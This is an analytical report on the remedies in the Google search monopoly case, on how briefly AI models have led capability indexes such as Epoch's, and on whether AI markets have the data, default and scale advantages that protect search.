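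Other measures address the cost of building a search engine and the lack of click data. Google must give "qualified competitors" part of its index and some of its records of what users searched for and clicked on, but not its advertising data. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, show that it plans to compete in or with search, and pose no risk to national security. The estimates from Bing and Cliqz suggest that the click data would help a newcomer much more than it would help Bing. But rivals get only a one-time snapshot, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*, so they would have to keep it up to date themselves.

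Google must also sell its search results and search ads to these competitors, an arrangement called syndication. A start-up could then offer good results on its first day and build its own engine gradually, as Neeva did with results from Bing. In the first year, the start-up may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries and must answer the rest itself or buy results elsewhere. The limit is meant to fall over the five years of the license. The cap stops companies from simply reselling Google's results, but it also means they need a lot of money from the start.

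### Why Google kept Chrome and its payments

About 20 percent of US searches go through Chrome's default search setting. Tasneem Chipty, an economist who testified for the government, estimated that selling the browser would move 7 percent of the market to Google's rivals. Mehta refused to order a sale. The appeals court requires clearer proof of cause and effect for a breakup than for other remedies, and after two trials he couldn't find that Google owed enough of its dominance to illegal conduct. He also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy," because Chrome relies on Google's systems for security, data storage and signing in.

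Mehta found the case for a payment ban stronger. Chipty predicted that a ban could move 31 percent of queries to rivals, although Mehta considered that figure speculative. He worried mainly about how Google's partners would respond. If Apple kept Google as the default for the sake of its customers, Google would get the same searches and save roughly $20 billion a year. If Apple switched to another engine, it would probably earn less, because many users would go back to Google and the new supplier wouldn't have to outbid Google. Mozilla warned that losing Google's payments could put Firefox out of business.

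Mehta also cited the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which estimated large losses for users if Bing became the default in every desktop browser. But that harm and Google's windfall are alternatives. Apple's customers would end up with an engine they like less only if Apple switched from Google, and then Google wouldn't get Apple's searches for free. The case against a ban is therefore somewhat weaker than a list of all the possible harms suggests, though the danger to Mozilla exists either way.

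Mehta accepted that continued payments could weaken the other remedies, and said he would reconsider banning them if competition didn't recover. One compromise would let Google pay companies for offering its search engine but not for making it the default. Nobody had proposed this to the court, so he had little evidence about how it would work. He also rejected choice screens, partly because the government hadn't shown that they increase competition.

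In September 2026 another judge declined to break up Google's advertising-technology business. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complained that two judges had now found that Google broke the law but left it the means to keep its position. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

### Waiting for the data

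The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but by late May Google had not had to share any data. According to MacRumors, the five-member technical committee that oversees the process had not set license terms or privacy safeguards, and nobody had decided how a company would qualify. Two of the committee's seats were still empty.

Google asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during its appeal. He refused because any sharing was still months away, so Google faced no immediate harm. The government hoped sharing could begin in the fall or winter, an estimate Mehta called "rosy." The government must warn the court 45 days before Google shares any data, and Google can then ask for a suspension again.

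At a hearing on October 30, Mehta said he was concerned that the preparations were taking so long, as Koenig reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026). In mid-November, more than nine months after the remedies took effect, the committee was still advising him on whether Google could safely supply results to AI companies, and rivals had apparently received nothing.

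The appeals court has scheduled the hearing for January, though both sides had hoped for December, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026). Google wants the judges to throw out the whole ruling. Failing that, it wants them to exclude companies such as OpenAI from the data sharing, arguing that their products didn't exist in the period the case covered.

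The federal and state governments want the D.C. Circuit to consider the ban on paying to be the default search engine, which Judge Mehta refused to impose. The states argue that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). If Google wins outright, the data-sharing remedy may end before anyone can see whether it works.

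A legal duty to share data hasn't been enough in Europe either. EU law already required Google to give rivals data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, but the European Commission opened proceedings over Google's noncompliance in early 2026, according to *Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026). Search engines can't license data under the Commission's new rules until January 2027.

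Cooper and Arnao offer a more encouraging precedent. In 1956 the US government made AT&T license all its patents for free, including those on the transistor. Researchers later found that the licensing increased innovation by 12 percent, compared with unlicensed patents in the same class of technology. But unlike a patented method, which engineers can use for years, a copy of the web starts to go out of date at once. The American remedy also covers much less data than the European one.

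### How the judge's view of AI changed

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, two years after the government sued Google. At the first trial, in the fall of 2023, no witness described such products as a near-term threat to search engines. In his 2024 ruling, Mehta accepted that AI might transform search, but found that it hadn't replaced the traditional parts of a search engine or much reduced the need for user data.

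The discussion had changed by the second trial, in the spring of 2025, when the first witness presented AI as a possible challenger to Google. Eddy Cue of Apple testified that he didn't think the established search companies could compete for Safari's default. He thought the opportunity belonged to companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity, a start-up whose chatbot answers questions with links to its sources. Apple was considering adding an AI product to Safari's search options.

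Mehta concluded that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. An important reason was that investors, who had long avoided search, were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

Mehta didn't think AI had removed the old barriers. Microsoft had added AI to Bing and believed it had caught up with Google's quality on desktop, yet no new distributor had made Bing its default, and as far as he knew, Bing had gained no market share. This helps reconcile his two opinions. Another search engine would still face most of the barriers he described in 2024, but a company might get around some of them by offering something other than a search engine.

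This prospect made the remedies stricter in one way and more lenient in another. Mehta let AI companies apply for Google's data and results because their chatbots also answer questions on almost any subject. But he also gave their progress as a reason to let Google keep paying for defaults. He was relying partly on competitors that had not yet won much of the market, and he hoped Google wouldn't simply outbid one with a better product.

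### How much searching has moved to chatbots

Google estimated that in March 2025 people sent about 1.2 billion queries a day to ChatGPT, more than 200 million to Meta's chatbot and 140 million to Gemini. Many of these were requests to write text, produce code or make images rather than searches. At the time, chatbots handled few of the commercial queries that earn Google its money. People also made little use of them for navigational queries, such as typing a bank's name to reach its website, which make up nearly 12 percent of Google queries.

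Apple's Eddy Cue testified that the number of Google searches in Safari had recently fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought chatbots were the likely cause. But a Google executive testified that US queries had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the usual links, in 2024. Both accounts can be true, because Safari is only one way to reach Google. AI Overviews may not have caused the increase, though Google found that people who used them searched more and were more satisfied with their results.

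AI Overviews now appear on about 80 percent of Google searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). Google has also added AI Mode, which lets people ask longer questions and follow-ups, as they would with a chatbot. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of Google queries grew faster than at any time in the previous five years.

Revenue did not keep pace. Google's search revenue was $63.35 billion that quarter, up 12 percent from a year earlier, after growth of 19 percent in the first quarter and 17 percent in the second. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026) reports that Google blamed currency movements most for the slowdown, but also said that queries in AI Mode earn less and that people wouldn't otherwise have made most of them.

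A later analysis, Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026), argues that the other causes of the slowdown are temporary, while the effect of AI Mode will grow as more people use it. Its author runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and so has an interest in the subject. Google may also learn to earn more from AI Mode, as it did from mobile search. But the slowdown shows that Google was willing to promote a product that earns less per query than its old one. In Reinganum's model, the fear of losing existing profits makes a monopolist invest less than a challenger, but that fear evidently didn't stop Google.

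Google's market share is a poor guide to how many questions people have moved to chatbots, because it covers only search engines. The Department of Justice says the share has been about 90 percent of US queries "for years," and Mehta found in September 2025 that no rival had taken any of it. Suppose people ask 100 questions, 90 on Google and 10 on other engines, and then move 30 percent of each to chatbots. Google now answers 63 and the other engines 7, so Google's share of search is still 90 percent.

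### What the remedies leave out

A chatbot's underlying model learns from text collected before a certain date, so on its own it has no information about later events. It can also produce false statements that sound plausible. Developers reduce both problems with grounding, in which the chatbot turns a person's question into a search query, sends it to a search engine and uses the pages that come back to write its answer. A company that wants to replace Google's search engine may therefore still need a search engine of its own.

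OpenAI asked Google to supply results for this purpose, and Google declined. After quality problems with other suppliers, OpenAI started building its own index. Google sells grounding to some companies, including Meta, but keeps certain features for Gemini.

The technical committee has told Mehta that Google can supply search results to AI companies while blocking grounding, as Koenig reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026). A chatbot could then presumably show Google's links beside an answer but not use them to write it. Grounding is probably what an AI company would want the results for most. The other measures have gaps as well:

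| Measure | What it leaves out when people ask a chatbot |
|---|---|
| No exclusive deals | Google needs no contract to put AI answers on its own results page |
| One-year limit on default contracts | Google can outbid AI companies every year, and Apple still signed a multi-year deal to use Gemini in its assistant, Siri |
| Shared index and user data | A snapshot can't answer questions about later events, and clicks on links may be a poor guide to answering long questions |
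| Syndicated results and ads | AI companies may be unable to use the results for grounding |

### Has AI already opened the market?

Mihir Kshirsagar, who works on technology policy at Princeton University, argues that AI companies entering search still face Google's advantages in scale, defaults and content. Sharma expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will do little to erode Google's power without help from governments. Google can use its index and user data to improve AI answers, and it's the default search engine on both iPhones and Android phones. It also has copies of far more web pages than Common Crawl, a public archive with about 3 billion pages in a recent release. Mehta refused to order Google to give publishers more control over how it uses their pages.

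Others can point out that AI brought new competition much sooner than the court did. By the end of 2024, ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users and partnerships with Apple and T-Mobile. Six years after the government sued, no search engine appears to have received any data under the judgment. Google told the appeals court that AI companies were already enormously successful without a share of what Google had built. ChatGPT now sells advertising, and Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that in September 2026 Amazon began letting some US advertisers buy ChatGPT ads through its system. Advertising revenue matters for defaults because a company can bid for default placement only as much as it expects to earn from the users it gains.

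The court also deserves some credit. A few weeks before the second trial, Google waived contract terms that had limited three Android partners' freedom to install and promote rival AI assistants. Motorola has since agreed to put Perplexity's app on new phones. Without the lawsuit, Google might have protected Gemini with the same sort of contracts it used for search.

AI seems to have made it easier to compete for people's questions, but not much easier to build a search engine. Whether Google's lead lasts depends partly on how much its existing advantages help it with chatbots. Microsoft's desktop programs were almost worthless on phones, but chatbots still need an index of the web, and Google can promote Gemini through Android and Chrome. The Gemini app reached a billion users in 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Still, Google already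 had its index, Android and Chrome in March 2025, when people sent ChatGPT almost nine times as many queries as Gemini.

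## How long have leads in AI models lasted so far?

Google has been the leading search engine for about two decades. Since early 2024, no AI model has stayed in first place for four months on the best-known combined measure of what models can do. These aren't directly comparable, because Google's lead is in customers, while the models' leads are in capability. But the models' short leads show how quickly rivals can match a leader's technology.

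### Putting models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Each is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is like ranking students who took different exams. If enough students took both physics and chemistry, a statistician can work out which exam was harder and rank everyone, including those who took only one.

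Epoch estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness s for each benchmark. It expects a model to score 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))) on a benchmark. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, a model at 160 should score 88 percent, and one at 170 should score 98 percent. A model at 180 can beat the one at 170 by less than 2 percentage points, so Epoch needs harder benchmarks to tell the best models apart.

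Epoch set its scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. These values are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

### Who has been first

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for about a year. The next longest lead was just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It belonged to OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place had changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

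Those numbers count models, and a company often overtakes itself. In the data that Epoch AI used for an analysis in September 2026, eight of the 17 changes replaced one OpenAI model with another, much as Gillette did with its razors. Companies have stayed in first place for longer than their models:

| Company in first place | Period | Models | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 |
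| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 6 |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 10 |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | o1-mini, o1 | 29 |
| Google | March to April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 31 |
| Google | November to December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 |
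| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 26 |
| Anthropic | From June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 12 by September |

From GPT-4's release to the end of August 2026, OpenAI led about 80 percent of the time, Anthropic 16 percent and Google 3 percent. OpenAI often regained the lead, which the seven-week median does not reflect.

Many of these leads were also very small. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run in first place by scoring 0.3 points higher, although each score was uncertain by several points. No model after o1 took first place by more than about 3 points. GPT-4, by contrast, scored more than 11 points higher than PaLM 2, which Google released two months later.

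Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results, which can change who led in the past. In its May 2026 data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was first for two weeks in February 2026, but in the September data it never led.

First place changed again in the fall, after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. The model topped the index at 166 points, 2 ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October, it shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

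Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead in October on a separate index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 later that month, Fable 5.2 kept its lead only at its most expensive setting. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that one setting lower, it tied with its rivals at 62.

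### The leading group

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only companies that have held first place on Epoch's index since GPT-4's release. The field could therefore be hard to enter even though the lead changes often. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the youngest of the three, in 2021, and it first took the lead less than three years later.

Several other developers have come close. These were the best scores by mid-August 2026 in Epoch's September data:

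| Developer | Best model | Score | When the top score passed this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Still first |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | March 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | March 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | March 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | February 2026 |
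| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | February 2026 |

Google had fallen about 5 points behind the leader, and the Chinese start-up Moonshot scored slightly higher than Google. But by October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points, level with Fable 5.1. A company that falls behind the leaders can evidently catch up within months if it can build a much better model.

Money alone doesn't guarantee a place among the leaders. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 1 point behind the leader. Its next major model, Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025 and was more than 11 points behind. Meta has narrowed the gap since then, but it has never been first.

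Elon Musk's xAI has come closest to joining the three leaders. Its Grok 4 was 0.6 points short of first place in July 2025. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 3 points higher than Grok 4. Epoch's speculative estimates imply that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. A rich newcomer could therefore nearly catch the leaders, but only briefly and at great expense.

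The leading models look closer together when people vote on their answers. On the Arena website, users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each, and the site converts their votes into chess-style ratings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's in early 2023. Under the usual chess formula, OpenAI's model would have won about three-quarters of their contests. By March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, so the highest-rated of the four would beat the lowest-rated only 53 percent of the time. But voters may not notice differences that matter in harder work.

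### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, help measure how fast capability spreads. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, or 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points.

To measure how far open-weight models lag, Epoch takes the best one available each day and finds the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if there is at least a 5 percent chance that it is better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag in 2026 rose from four months to six.

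Epoch AI also compared countries and found that every leading model since 2023 was American. Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is longer than the open-weight lag, although Chinese companies now make most of the best open-weight models. The lenient test may explain part of the difference. Also, some of the best earlier open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1, were American.

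The measured lag also depends on how one handles the intervals between releases. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a score of 157.3 points. K3 came 5.3 months after the leading model just below that score, released on February 5, and 4.4 months after the one just above it, released on March 5. Measured against a smooth trend line through the leading models, its lag was 5.1 months. All three lags are shorter than the seven-month average, so the best Chinese model was somewhat closer to the frontier than usual that summer.

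K3 was a surprise partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 arrived ten weeks later and rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited it as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks didn't test the capabilities Amodei was talking about. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October analysis that put the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, which is within Amodei's range.

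K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot released it, behind a Claude Fable model and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

### How capability spreads

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. Many Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

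Followers can learn from published research, or from knowing that something works. Working from limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Ho cites an estimate that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power that o1 did, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

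Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs, as engineers do in the chip industry. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral. But others move to the leading companies, which pay more. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

In another method, often called distillation, a follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. When DeepSeek did this with answers from its R1 model, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent, so a very small model can't learn everything from the stronger one.

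Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from Claude. Ho thinks distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, which makes it the most promising of these methods. But Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3 and that Moonshot succeeded mainly by scaling up known methods well. Leaders can also make copying harder. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI announced stronger protections against unauthorized distillation with GPT-6.2.

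Open weights let a company start from another company's trained model, as DeepSeek did when it built its smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. But the leaders can study open models too, and ideas that help everyone equally don't reduce a tenfold gap in computing power.

The falling cost of AI makes last year's best performance widely available to users, but it doesn't help a follower match this year's. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $13 today would cost $1 in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the decline as faster than for any other transformative technology.

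Ho concludes that followers with so little computing power probably can't catch up completely. Even if they learned every secret on the day a model came out, they might need three months to train their own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. K3, released three months after Ho's essay, fits this view fairly well. It was still about 5 points behind the leading model, though the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points earlier that year.

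### Are the leads really this short?

Public indexes omit models that companies keep to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners were already using to find software flaws while it was unavailable to the public. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival finishes and releases an equal one in August, the public record shows a lag of four months, but the real lag is seven. If the rival also waited three months before releasing its model, the public and real lags would be equal.

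Followers may also look closer to the leaders than they are because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. When Artificial Analysis added many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks to its index in October 2026, Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of percent, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. This casts doubt on low estimates based on older versions of the index, such as the 3.4 months in *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb.

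The choice of tests can also change which model leads. Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's release, partly because models had nearly reached the ceiling on one test. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Astra shrank from 5 points to 2 and then to a tie, though neither model had changed. On Epoch's index, Astra was better at mathematics and Fable 5.1 at software engineering, so which model ranks first may depend on the skills an index emphasizes.

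The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. According to Epoch, the top score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and by 14 a year afterward, so a follower four months behind is now almost 5 points behind instead of 2.

Even a constant gap in points may matter more over time. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly doubled the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If that relationship still holds, a leader that is 8 points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long as its follower can. The difference in task length would then grow from 40 minutes when the leader can do one-hour tasks to 16 hours when it can do 24-hour tasks.

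## Do AI markets share the features that protect search?

A company can match a rival's AI model within months and still fail to win the rival's customers. Bing came close to Google's quality on desktop computers and gained little from it. How long an early AI leader can keep its market after rivals match its models therefore depends on whether AI has anything like the click data, defaults and habits that protect Google.

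### What economists expected

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market in which OpenAI was far ahead, with the most capable model, GPT-4, and the most popular chatbot. They revised that account in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), where they counted 14 companies whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4 in users' ratings. They raised the count to 16 in the November version. OpenAI had also cut the price of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

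Korinek and Vipra still saw forces that could concentrate the market later. Many online platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before most companies gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Economies of scale, network effects, data feedback loops and user inertia drove this pattern. AI models have similar economies of scale, and their users are also slow to switch. But network effects are much weaker, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbor joins.

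Azoulay and colleagues also expect a few companies to dominate, but for a different reason. They doubt that patents or secrecy can keep rivals out for long. In March 2023 the trained parameters of Meta's Llama model leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, start-ups and academic groups had built 30 percent of their language models on Llama or its close descendants. But Azoulay and colleagues think rivals can't easily copy the other things they need, such as computing power, systems for running models, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and feedback from users. Newcomers would then mostly build applications on a few giants' models, as app makers do on phones. The researchers thought the best hope for an open market was a "rogue" giant, probably Meta, that gave its models away for its own reasons. Chinese companies have since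 taken over much of that role.

Gans (2024) argues in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that the outcome depends largely on whether companies can trade data. Suppose a hospital chain owns a million X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. If it sells them to any developer that asks, a newcomer can train a system as good as the incumbent's. If one developer buys exclusive rights, the others may never catch up. Gans distinguishes this training data from input data, which a model needs to handle a particular case, such as a new patient's X-ray. A newcomer with an excellent model might still be unable to help a patient whose records are in a rival's system.

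These accounts imply different remedies. If Gans is right, an open market in data could do a lot to keep AI competitive. But if Azoulay and colleagues are right, a newcomer could buy all the data it wanted and still lack the computing power to use it.

### Learning from users

A search engine gets click data only by having users, but an AI developer can collect public text, buy private collections, pay people to write and grade answers, or use one model to produce training material for another. Korinek and Vipra call such model-produced material synthetic data and describe it as a way to replace data with computing power. They cite an estimate that about 70 percent of the training data for GPT-5 would be synthetic.

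Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that data is not currently a barrier to entry because developers can get training data from thriving open and commercial markets. Korinek and Vipra are more concerned, citing a finding that 79 percent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawler. A company that starts today may have to pay for text that older developers collected without paying before the blocks. But a rich newcomer can buy that text, whereas nobody could buy Google's click records before a court ordered Google to share some of them.

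Users' feedback helps developers improve their models, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main source of better quality, and Azoulay and colleagues thought it too early to say whether it would favor companies with many users. Elon Musk's xAI suggests that a developer can manage without this feedback at first. The company started in March 2023 with no chatbot users to learn from, though it could draw on posts from Musk's social network, X. Seventeen months later, it had the third-highest-rated model. No search start-up has come that close to Google since Google took the lead.

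Businesses own much of the data that makes AI useful to them. A manufacturer can use years of maintenance records to adapt a model to its machinery, and it can take those records with it if it switches suppliers.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

Training the best models is expensive, and the cost has been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another estimate that such spending had grown about 3.09-fold a year. If that rate continued, the computing power for a leading model would cost about $37 billion in 2028.

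A rising cost of entry needn't reduce the number of competitors if customers' spending grows as fast. Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell which would grow faster. OpenAI's revenue has at least kept up with the old cost trend. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at almost three times that of a year earlier. But OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, so it still depends on investors, while Google can pay for Gemini out of its profits from search.

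AI may offer smaller savings from size than search does, because every answer uses a noticeable amount of computing power. A company can spread the cost of training a model over a billion users, but it has to pay for each answer separately. Azoulay and colleagues mention an informal estimate that running ChatGPT cost more each week than training GPT-4 had in total, but Korinek and Vipra treat the cost of running a model as low compared with the cost of training it. Running costs matter more for agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf and, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, use far more computing per task than a chatbot does.

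A newcomer can also sell AI without training a model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The number of companies running models for customers there rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because new companies offered open-weight models that others had made. Search has no equivalent, since nobody can download Google's index and start a business with it. The most expensive part of the AI market, making closed models, was much harder to enter. Only 10 companies on OpenRouter made them, and that number hadn't changed since April 2025.

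The OECD counted the developers that offered the best performance available at some price. The number rose from two to eight in three years, and each developer usually kept its place for only a few months.

### Chips and cloud computing

Most AI developers depend on a few suppliers for computing power. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 74 percent of the cloud market, in which customers rent computers. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

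Some of these suppliers compete with their own customers. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, which compete with Google's own Gemini. Such a supplier could favor its own model when chips are scarce, or offer a discount to customers who buy its cloud service and AI together. The OECD considers both to be risks.

Large technology companies have also absorbed small developers without formally taking them over. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up, and paid Inflection $650 million for a license. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups that year. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of leading models was an important reason for these deals.

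Control of chips and data centers could keep AI in the hands of a few companies for a long time, but it wouldn't necessarily protect today's leading developer. OpenAI has rented much of its computing power, so a shortage might hurt it more than it would hurt Google, which designs its own AI chips.

### ChatGPT's lead in users

ChatGPT was not the first chatbot, but it was the early leader by a wide margin, and four years after its release it still has the most users. In that sense OpenAI's lead in users has lasted much better than its lead in models, which it has lost and regained several times. But its share of users has shrunk. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* gives these estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower, which cover 25 markets:

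| Assistant | Monthly users, December 2025 | Monthly users, May 2026 | Share, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.05 billion | 1.11 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 533 million | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | 60 million | 245 million | 10.3% |

ChatGPT's share fell from 65.3 percent in December 2024. Google's share of search never fell like that. However, these shares seem to come from adding up every assistant's users, so a person who uses two assistants counts twice. If ten people all use ChatGPT and five of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100 to 67 percent although nobody has left. Double counting may explain part of the actual decline, since ChatGPT gained about 60 million users while its share was falling.

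ChatGPT's lead looks larger by other measures. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounted for 61 billion of the 76 billion visits to six chatbots in September 2026. If both sets of estimates are roughly right, the typical ChatGPT user opens it several times as often as the typical user of a rival opens theirs. But the estimates cover different services and months, and Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of daily U.S. users of chatbot mobile apps also fell, from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026.

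Far fewer people pay for AI chatbots than use them. Asianet Newsable's *a16z report* cites findings by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that only 4.5 percent of US consumers were paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. ChatGPT had three times as many US subscribers as either rival. The top tenth of spenders accounted for about half of spending, so losing a few heavy spenders to a better product could cost a company more than losing many casual users.

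### Revenue

A large lead in users hasn't guaranteed steady growth in sales. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) says OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. For scale, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026.

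Revenue comparisons between AI companies can mislead because the companies count sales differently. If a business pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the developer receives $20 of it, one method records $100 of revenue and the other $20. In September, many outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) says that figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

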